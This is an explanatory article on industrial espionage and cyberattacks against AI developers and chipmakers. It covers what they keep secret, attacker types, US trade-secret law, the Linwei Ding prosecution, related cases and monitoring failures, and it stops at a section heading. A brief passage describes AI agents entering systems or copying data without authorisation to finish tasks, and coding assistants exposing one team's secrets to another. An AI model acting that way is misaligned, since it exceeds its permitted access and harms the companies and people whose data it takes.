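# Industrial espionage and cyberattacks against AI companies and chipmakers

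## What is worth stealing, and who steals it

Industrial espionage is taking a company's secrets by illicit means, whoever benefits. Against artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the firms that make their chips, it ranges from an engineer copying files before leaving for a rival to a state intelligence service spending years inside a network. Some attackers try instead to disrupt the work, for example by spoiling a model's training or halting a factory. Only a handful of firms lead either industry, and the United States and China both treat the technology as a matter of national security, so a theft that might once have ended in a lawsuit between two companies can now involve prosecutors and spy agencies.

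### What the companies keep secret

An AI company's most concentrated asset is a finished model. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and the code to run them can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building and training models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, sorts these by stage into methods that improve the main training run, methods that improve a model after that run, and methods that make a finished model cheaper to operate or better at answering. Companies also guard their training data, the text, images and worked examples from which a model learns.

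The technology behind computing clusters, in which thousands of chips have to work as one machine, is also worth stealing. In January 2026, a US jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets of this kind. According to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026), the stolen files described Google's own AI processors, the software that lets the chips communicate and spreads work across thousands of them, and a custom network card that carries the traffic.

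Chipmakers have a different set of secrets. A circuit design specifies where every transistor and wire on a chip goes. A process recipe is the exact sequence of steps, often many hundreds, that a factory follows to make a given kind of chip, along with the settings and materials it uses. The drawings, control software and maintenance procedures for the machines that carry out those steps are also secret.

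### From chip designer to AI developer

Few firms hold all of these assets, because the industry divides the work. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, outsources manufacturing to foundries (University of Iowa Henry Fund, 2025), which make chips that other companies design. The largest foundry is TSMC, whose process recipes became the subject of a criminal case in Taiwan. Foundries buy their machines from equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. AI processors also need very fast memory, which SK hynix and Samsung make. Nvidia and SK hynix have a multiyear partnership to develop the next generation of this memory.

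The finished systems go into data centres. NVIDIA says Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure will be among the first cloud providers to install its Rubin chips. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and run their models in such data centres. Google designs processors, runs data centres and trains models.

This arrangement gives companies other than the owner access to each secret. A foundry has to hold its customers' circuit designs, an equipment maker's engineers work inside the foundry, and a cloud provider may store a developer's weights. A thief can target whichever company protects the secret least.

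### How the assets differ

What a thief can do with an asset depends largely on its size, how much unwritten know-how it takes to use, and how fast it loses value. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, a conspicuous amount to move out of a network. But weights are easy to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that whoever holds them can run and adapt the model without doing any research.

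Algorithmic secrets can be tiny. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Others run to tens of thousands of lines. Experts RAND consulted thought an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. RAND saw no strong link between how valuable such a secret is and how easy it is to guard. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, but can then apply it to one model after another. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

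Both assets lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that trend holds, a rival can match a stolen model two years later with roughly an eighth of the computing power its owner used. Individual methods vary much more, and can give an advantage for anywhere from weeks to years before others discover them.

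In chipmaking, know-how matters more. A recipe may fit in a set of documents or photographs, but settings that work in one factory need retuning in another, and much of the skill this takes exists only in experienced engineers' heads. An old recipe can still be very valuable to a firm several generations behind. A circuit design is closer to a finished product, but its designers fit it to one foundry's process, so the thief needs a foundry that can and will make it. RAND's analysis supports the first two rows below; the rest are rougher judgements.

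| Asset | Size to copy | Unwritten know-how needed | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large, up to terabytes | Low, given chips and the code to run them | Fast, as better models appear |
| Algorithmic secrets | From a sentence to a large codebase | Moderate to high | Weeks to years |
| Training data | Very large | Low to moderate | Slow |
| Cluster design | Thousands of pages, plus software | High | With each hardware generation |
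| Circuit designs | Large files | Moderate, plus a willing foundry | With each chip generation |
| Process recipes | Small | Very high | Slow for a firm that is behind |
| Manufacturing equipment | Drawings are portable, machines are not | Very high | Slow |

### Trade secrets and economic espionage

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) requires that the information not be generally known to others who could profit from it, so a method can qualify only if competitors lack it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Proper means include taking apart a chip bought on the open market and arriving at the same method independently.

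What counts as "reasonable steps" is open to argument. The US Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) cites a case over Goodyear's tyre-building machines. The appeals court held that a jury could find a fence, a security checkpoint and confidentiality agreements sufficient, and that a company need not hide its secrets from its own staff. Ding's lawyer argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets, but the jury convicted Ding.

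US criminal law distinguishes theft of trade secrets from economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to profit and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. The benefit may be strategic or reputational instead of financial, and prosecutors need not prove intent to harm the owner. A foreign company counts as a beneficiary only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. An engineer who takes files to a private start-up abroad can be convicted of economic espionage only if prosecutors link the theft to a foreign government.

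Secrets that people carry in their heads are harder to protect by law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Justice Department holds that memorising a trade secret can amount to stealing it, but that the law does not cover skill and knowledge an employee has lawfully built up. When the secret is an algorithm a few lines long, the two may be very hard to tell apart.

### The attackers and their motives

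An insider is someone who misuses access that an employer or client legitimately gave them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US intelligence research programme on tampered AI models, explains that insiders begin with valid credentials and know the systems, so they do not have to get past a company's defences as outsiders do. A departing employee usually wants material for the next job or for a company of their own, which makes documents, code and recipes more attractive than weights. Employees can also expose the same material through carelessness. Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets* describes how Samsung employees reportedly pasted code from a semiconductor database, and code for broken equipment, into ChatGPT to get help with it.

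Competitors want to save time. They seldom need to break in, because they can hire people who know the target's methods or pressure a supplier they share with it. A rival that already has a factory or a large stock of chips gains the most, since it can use a stolen method immediately. Criminal gangs want money and don't need to understand what they have taken. They can demand payment by threatening to publish it or by locking the victim's computers.

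State services want capability for their own country's companies and armed forces, and they can wait to get it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that a crime syndicate's operation takes about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state service takes the equivalent of 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The few top-priority operations of the most capable states take up to 1,000 people and $1 billion. An earlier RAND study (2024), which also set out five security levels for guarding weights, estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, compared with more than 80 percent for the best-resourced state.

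States use human methods as well as hacking. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes efforts to recruit employees of US AI companies, and schemes in which impostors use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs. The 20 specialists who advised RAND on algorithmic secrets ranked human methods, including bribery, extortion and planting job candidates, as the highest-priority threat. Their ranking is expert judgement, and nobody has a count of incidents to check it against.

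The types overlap. An employee may steal for a state, or steal first and look for a sponsor afterwards.

AI agents that act without authorisation are the newest type of thief. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and it may enter a system or copy data because that helps it finish a task, rather than to sell the data. A milder version of the problem arises inside companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access can show one team's secrets to someone on another. US trade secret law applies to individuals and organisations, so prosecutors would have to show that a person or company behind the agent had the required intent.

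### Export controls as a motive

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools that make them, which raises the value of anything that helps a Chinese firm build its own chips or do more with the ones it has. The controls even cover chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules. *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (The Energy Mag, 2026) reports that Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government required a licence to export one of them, the H20, to China. Amodei, who supports the controls, put Nvidia about four years ahead of its Chinese rival Huawei in March 2025. A stolen recipe or circuit design could narrow such a gap, and stolen training methods could partly make up for it. At the rate of progress RAND reports, a year of new methods is worth about as much as tripling the number of chips, though many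 of those methods are published openly. The controls strengthened an existing motive for theft. Congress had outlawed economic espionage in 1996, long before the broad chip restrictions of 2022.

### Four grades of evidence

Accusations of theft are common in both industries, but some are much better established than others. The strongest are proved in court, by a verdict or a guilty plea. For example, The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that Ding was found guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft after an 11-day trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing, so the verdict could still be overturned.

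The next category is incidents that the victim admits. OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device hidden in one of its offices, according to the Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. This establishes that the device existed, but no court has yet tested OpenAI's claim that a specific employee planted it. Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with unlawful interception of conversations, which is a separate offence from trade secret theft. His trial is set for 20 January, according to Constantin (2026), *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. The National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that the authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government took part.

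A company or government may also assert a theft without giving outsiders proof they can test. Amodei said in 2025 that people were surely trying to steal algorithmic secrets and "may be succeeding". He was asking for more government help with security at the time, so his claim calls for some caution. Even a detailed indictment is this kind of assertion until a court has tested it.

Reports from unnamed sources are the weakest grade of evidence. They are sometimes the first sign of a real theft, but readers cannot judge who is speaking or why, and repetition can make the reports seem more reliable than they are. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. It cites a Reuters story that relied on a Chinese news source, and it acknowledges that information is limited.

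Even the well-documented cases are a skewed sample. Many victims have good reason to settle quietly, because disclosing a theft may alarm investors and customers, and a trial could expose the secret again, although US courts can order the parties to keep it confidential. Other victims never discover the theft. Ding copied files for about a year, and Google learned of his start-up only after he had presented it to investors in China. Someone who memorises a method leaves even less evidence, and the Justice Department advises companies without evidence of copying that a civil suit may serve them better than a criminal referral. Thieves who copy files onto traceable accounts are therefore over-represented among the known cases. Companies and governments that want tougher controls, on the other hand, have an incentive to claim more theft than they can prove, so neither the number of convictions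 nor the volume of warnings measures how much theft takes place.

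## Employees who take AI secrets: the Google engineer and others

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best-documented insider theft at an AI company, because prosecutors had to prove it at a public trial. The jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft, but seven months later, in August 2026, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all the espionage counts. Many web pages still list the espionage convictions. Ding now stands convicted only of seven counts of trade secret theft, and both he and the government are appealing.

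### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes his work and the thefts. Ding wrote software that made graphics processing units (GPUs) run efficiently in Google's data centres. Google buys its GPUs from another company and also designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Ding's job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the machines, the software that manages them and the models that run on them. He had agreed in writing to keep such material strictly confidential, take no copies when he left, and do no outside work in Google's lines of business.

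Ding uploaded documents to a personal Google Cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied the contents of the original files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a Google security manager told the jury that this worked because cutting and pasting stripped out the information that identified Google as the author. Without that information, a system that checks for company files leaving the network has much less to recognise them by.

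### Rongshu and Zhisuan

On 13 June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, began emailing Ding about a job. The emails included an offer to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus an annual bonus and shares. Rongshu wanted to build software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs, which was close to Ding's work at Google. He was in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023, and from December he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. In April 2023 its chief executive told potential investors that Ding was the company's chief technology officer. Ding did not tell Google about his involvement with Rongshu.

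By the end of May 2023 Ding had also founded and was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It proposed to build a cluster management system, software that assigns work to the thousands of chips in an AI data centre. Ding applied for Zhisuan to join MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and coaches start-ups. According to prosecutors, he signed seven percent of Zhisuan over to a MiraclePlus affiliate that November in return for investment, and four days later he pitched the company to investors in Beijing. He then sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that referred to Google's platform of ten thousand processors and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

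Ding also exaggerated his credentials. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI agent testified that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had listed as a business reference.

### How Google found out

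On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google detected the transfer. On 8 December, Ding told a company investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed an affidavit stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything from his job. He did not mention the earlier uploads or either Chinese company.

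During the same week, Ding appeared to be coming in to the office because another employee scanned Ding's access badge at the entrance to his building in the United States on 4, 6 and 8 December. The employee, whom Bloomberg Government describes as one of Ding's former interns, later told Google that Ding had asked for the scans.

Six days after signing the affidavit, Ding booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January 2024. On 26 December he resigned, giving 5 January as his last day. He also downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned, so it came after the affidavit in which he swore that he no longer had any such files.

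Google learned of the Beijing pitch on about 29 December, more than a month after Ding gave it. The company then suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his activity history, where it found the year of uploads. It also saw the employee scanning Ding's badge on the entrance footage. Security staff collected the laptop on 4 January, and the FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight. A week later, agents searched the cloud accounts under a second warrant and found the files.

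A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 a superseding indictment, which replaced the first, charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

### What the files covered

No single chip has the memory or speed to train a large model, so developers divide the work among thousands. Each chip does its share of a calculation and then exchanges results with others before the next step can start. If the links are slow or the software schedules the work badly, expensive processors sit idle. Much of the skill in building an AI supercomputer is therefore in making the machines, network and software work together, rather than in the chips themselves.

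The seven categories of secrets in the 2025 indictment follow that structure. Three concern TPUs: the detailed specifications of the chip's main components, the design of the machines and systems that hold the chips, and the software that lets TPUs communicate and divides jobs among them. The components include the links between chips and the connection to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds the processor. Two cover Google's GPU systems. Other companies make the GPUs, and Google designs the machines that house them and the software that lets thousands of them work together. The last two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over data traffic from a server's central processor. Google's version contains its own chip component for moving large amounts of data with little delay.

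The four counts in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) named specific generations of hardware, including versions 4 and 6 of the TPU. Google did not publicly announce its sixth-generation TPU until May 2024, more than a year after the last of the charged uploads, so some of the material described a product that competitors could not yet have examined. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over its US rivals Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. None of the seven categories covers model weights.

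### How much Ding took

Published figures for the size of the theft vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files in 2024 and more than 1,000 in 2025, counting all uploaded files that contained confidential information, whether or not they held trade secrets. The government gave the most exact total in court, 1,255 documents or about 14,000 pages, as reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors identified only 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

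When it announced the verdict, the Department of Justice said that Ding had stolen more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. That is probably the combined length of those 105 documents, at about 20 pages each. The Hacker News reported 2,000 documents, apparently mistaking pages for files. Mint still used the figure of 500 files in its report of the sentencing in September 2026, long after prosecutors had revised it.

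### The two offences

Section 1832 of title 18 of the U.S. Code covers theft of trade secrets, and section 1831 covers economic espionage. The table compares the elements of the two offenses.

| Element | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending, receiving or possessing a trade secret without authorisation | The same |
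| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Who benefits | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic, tactical or reputational |
| State of mind about the benefit | The thief intends it | The thief intends it or knows it will result |
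| Harm to the owner | The thief intends it or knows it will result | Not required |
| Maximum for an individual, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Ding tried to have the espionage charges dismissed before trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one. Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports. Section 1831 does not require a government to have taken part or the thief to have handed anything over, so long as the thief had the necessary intent or knowledge. Chhabria thought the allegation that Zhisuan had been marketing its services to public universities and municipal governments in China was enough for the charges to go to trial.

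Chhabria found the government's other theory, that Ding knew of China's national AI plans and wanted to advance them, much weaker. The judge called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than to benefit himself through an opportunity it offered. Helping China as a country would not be enough, since the offence concerns its government.

### The trial and the verdict

At the trial in January 2026, the two sides disagreed first about whether Google had taken reasonable steps to protect the documents. Google's measures included guards, badge-controlled doors, monitoring of file transfers and confidentiality agreements. Prosecutors said Google also restricted the relevant files to employees whose work involved them. The defence replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents Ding copied, and that the company labelled confidential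 material incoherently. The jury gave no reasons, as is usual, but its verdict means it thought Google's measures were sufficient.

The two sides also disagreed about what the files were worth. Prosecutors called an MIT computer science professor to help show that Google's technology was secret and extremely valuable. They told jurors that the files would let Ding skip much of the design process for an AI supercomputer. A defence expert testified that nobody could replicate Google's system from the files and that they had minimal value to competitors.

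Grant Fondo, Ding's lead lawyer, stressed that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. That argument might have helped in a civil suit over damages, but section 1832 makes it a crime to copy a secret with the required intent, even if the thief never uses it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, another defence lawyer told jurors that being a bad employee is not a crime. The jury convicted Ding on every count after three hours.

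The FBI described the result as the first conviction anywhere on AI-related economic espionage charges. It lasted less than seven months.

### Why the espionage counts failed

On 29 June 2026, Chhabria upheld the theft counts and refused a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Section 1832 covers a benefit to anyone but the owner, so the government didn't need to prove anything more about whom Ding meant to benefit.

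The espionage counts were difficult to prove because a defendant must have the guilty state of mind when committing the act. The uploads on which prosecutors had based their case ran from May 2022 to April 2023, but the evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state came from the following autumn and winter. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation citing national policies on AI. In December he drafted an application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, which pays people who work abroad to bring their expertise to China. In it, he wrote that his product would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors also presented evidence that Ding wanted to help two state-controlled bodies develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

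At a hearing on the question, prosecutors argued that a jury could find Ding had planned to work with the state from the beginning, as early as May 2022. Chhabria answered that it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors also pointed to the download in December 2023, when Ding's interest in government customers was well documented, and called it part of one continuing crime. Chhabria said the theft was complete once Ding had uploaded the files, and that nobody had told the jury the download was itself a theft. Fondo said the government could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

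Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven counts on 20 August. His order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria found that by late 2023 Ding had, at most, developed an intention "to make money off the Chinese government". A judge may set aside a guilty verdict in this way only if no rational jury could have reached it on the evidence. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria called this "the rare criminal trial" in which that had happened.

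The ruling is narrower than some coverage suggests. It leaves in place Chhabria's earlier view that a thief can commit economic espionage without contact with a foreign government, and that a plan to sell services to public bodies may count as evidence of intent. Prosecutors would have had a better chance if they had charged the December download as a separate theft, but they would still have had to persuade the court that taking money from a government is the same as intending to benefit it.

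### The jury dispute and the sentence

Ding's lawyers also asked Chhabria to overturn the whole verdict, arguing that prosecutors had improperly excluded people of Chinese descent from the jury. US lawyers may reject a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, but the Supreme Court has held since 1986 that they may not do so because of race. Chhabria denied the motion in June 2026 (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). At a hearing in April 2025, according to Law360, he had said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country.

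Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had sought nearly six years, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026), and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding's lawyers said that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that Zhisuan was defunct and that he faced possible removal from the United States. The risk of removal may explain why the sentence was a day short of a year, because US immigration law treats a theft conviction with a sentence of a year or more as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very hard to avoid.

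The standard range under the federal sentencing guidelines was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, so the sentence was about twice the top of the range. The guidelines base the punishment for theft largely on the victim's financial loss. A range that low implies that the court attributed little measurable loss to a theft that prosecutors had presented as a threat to national security. Chhabria thought the range too lenient and called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He had described the evidence in his acquittal order 12 days earlier as showing a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Atkins (2026). The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, unless the first refers to how persistently Ding copied files and the second to how poorly he planned to use them.

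Ding must also pay Google a little over $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

Courts in the same district have given other engineers similar sentences. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving, and later worked at Uber. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 charges and in 2020 was sentenced to 18 months in prison. The judge called his offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Peter Kisang Kim, who took files from the chip designer Broadcom and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, was sentenced to eight months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced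 To Eight Months In Prison*.

### Sanctions and appeals

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from significant theft of US trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The law authorising such sanctions came into force that day, so the accusation can cover only the last four months of the year-long uploads and what Ding did later. The State Department made its own finding without needing to convince a jury, so the sanctions do not depend on the failed espionage counts.

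MiraclePlus is a prominent target of the US sanctions. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, founded it as the successor to a Chinese branch of the American start-up programme Y Combinator. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing and says nobody contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The denial conflicts with the indictment, in which prosecutors described a signed agreement with a MiraclePlus affiliate, although a signature does not prove that the money arrived. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

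The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction. The constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same crime does not prevent the government's appeal, because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without another trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for such an appeal demanding. Still, appeal judges judge afresh whether the evidence was sufficient and draw reasonable inferences in the prosecution's favour. The more serious obstacle is that prosecutors never argued to the jury that the December download was a theft.

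### When staff move between AI companies

Ding copied documents, which made it fairly easy to identify what he had taken. In many disputes between AI companies, an engineer has simply gone to work for a competitor, taking years of experience with them. California, where many leading developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a rival. Employers who want to limit what a departing engineer does next therefore tend to sue over trade secrets.

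xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that makes the Grok models, brought such a suit against its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files to a personal device. According to the complaint, Li admitted taking files and covering his tracks when the company confronted him, and xAI later found further material that he had not disclosed. In September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. This was an emergency measure to protect xAI's information, not a finding that Li had stolen it.

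xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging that its rival had hired away Li and other employees in order to obtain xAI's source code and the methods it used to build data centres quickly. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, while allowing xAI to file an amended one. xAI had described what its departing employees did, but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to take secrets or used any after they arrived. Hiring several people from one competitor, even within a few months, does not by itself make the new employer responsible for what they carried out.

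Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the federal law that lets companies sue over trade secret theft, a court may restrict someone's new job if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, but not merely because of what the person knows. Engineers may use their general skills in a new job, such as judging which training runs will fail or finding a fault in a large cluster, but not secrets they have memorised.

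In practice, this means trade secret law protects AI companies much better against careless copying than against the loss of their best ideas. Copied files are decisive evidence because each has a date and an owner, and moving one to a personal account just before resigning is hard to explain innocently. An engineer who remembers a training method and uses it at the next company may harm the former employer more than Ding harmed Google, but the employer would struggle to prove that the method was secret, that the engineer brought it from memory and that the new colleagues had not already thought of it.

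### The Iran-linked charges

In February 2026, prosecutors in the district where Ding was tried charged three engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi, with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The files concerned mobile device processors, including their security and cryptography, rather than the large AI systems described in Ding's files. Prosecutors allege that the defendants moved hundreds of files to a messaging platform and personal devices, that some of the material reached Iran, and that the defendants destroyed evidence and lied about what they had done.

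Google's security staff noticed Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023 and cut off her access. According to the indictment, she then signed an affidavit saying she had not shared confidential information outside the company. Prosecutors say that in December, the night before she and Khosravi travelled to Iran, she took about two dozen photographs of his work computer screen, which displayed another company's processor secrets.

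Prosecutors charged the defendants with theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage. That fits the reason Ding's espionage counts later failed. Evidence that files reached a country, even one under heavy US sanctions, does not prove that the person who took them meant to benefit its government. Section 1832 is enough if the defendants meant to benefit themselves or a later employer. It also does not matter whether the engineers lawfully knew the material, because an employee allowed to read a processor design at work has no right to keep a private copy and does not need one to use their engineering skills.

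### What monitoring caught and missed

Google's monitoring did not stop Ding's uploads, which went on for about a year. The company logged file transfers, ran a data loss prevention system (software that watches for confidential material leaving the network) and kept records of badge scans and logins, which both automated tools and analysts reviewed. Ding's copying method helped him evade the software. The destination may have helped too, since an upload from Google's network to Google's own cloud service looks less suspicious than one to an outside server.

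When Google searched its records of Ding's activity in late December 2023, it found the earlier uploads almost at once. It could have made the same search three weeks before, when it caught him sending files to a personal account from China. Instead it interviewed him and accepted his affidavit, and he still had all the documents in the cloud. A company that catches an employee moving confidential files should review that person's transfers over the past year or more before accepting any explanation. It should run the same check on anyone who resigns from a sensitive post. Thieves often begin copying long before they give notice, and Ding began 19 months before he resigned.

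Badge scans are a weak control and can mislead security staff about where an employee is. Google had an automated warning for "impossible" locations, which alerted security staff if someone logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. The design was sensible, but Google discovered the borrowed badge only by watching video footage after the scheme had collapsed. Matching badge records to travel bookings or entrance cameras would be more reliable, but it would give employees somewhat less privacy.

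Wide access made the theft easier. "Google chose openness over security," Fondo said, according to The Hacker News. He was making a legal argument, but he described a real choice. Engineers find faults and reuse one another's work faster when they can read most of what the company writes, and Ding's job would have required access to some of the GPU documents even under stricter rules. It is less clear that he needed the specifications of an unreleased TPU. A company can keep most of its documents open to employees but require them to request access to the few hundred that a competitor would value most, which also makes unusual requests easier to notice.

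Exit checks mostly depend on the employee's honesty. Ding signed a false declaration, prosecutors say Ghandali did too, and xAI says Li disclosed only part of what he had. Such statements help in court, since a proven lie is good evidence of intent, but they do not recover any files. Inspecting devices and accounts can find copies that an employee did not disclose, but not those in accounts the company doesn't know about. A photograph of a screen taken with a private phone does not appear in the company's file-transfer logs.

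## How chipmaking secrets leave the factory

Photographs and handwritten notes are an even bigger problem for chip factories than for software companies, because a single page of settings can contain the results of years of experiments. Hackers have also broken into chip companies, but the best-documented thefts of manufacturing methods involve engineers who had legitimate access to them.

### What a process recipe contains

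A factory builds chips by repeating a few operations on a disc of silicon called a wafer. It deposits a thin layer of material, prints a pattern on it with light, etches away the parts the pattern leaves exposed, cleans the wafer and measures the result. An advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps and about three months. The recipe for a chip lists the steps in order and, for each one, the machine, gases or chemicals, temperature, pressure, electrical power and duration. It also specifies how far each setting may drift before an engineer has to intervene.

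In etching, for example, a machine turns gas into plasma, which eats away the exposed material. Stopping slightly too early leaves material that can connect parts of the circuit that should be separate, while running too long damages the layer underneath. The right duration depends on the gas mixture, the wear on the machine and what earlier steps did to the wafer, so engineers have to find it by processing many test wafers. Their records of settings that failed are valuable too, because a competitor who has them can skip those experiments.

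Court orders restricting who may read evidence in criminal cases give some idea of what chipmakers consider secret. In one such order, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (2025) listed the material TSMC wanted to protect, including the composition and thickness of protective layers, the settings for cleaning solutions and the quality measures of individual factories. In another case, the same court (2026) recorded TSMC's argument that a competitor with its data could copy its successes and enter the market sooner. That case concerned a 0.13-micron process, which dates from around 2001. The claim is plausible because factories still use processes of that age to make power-control chips, though TSMC had a reason to stress the harm.

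### The arithmetic of yield

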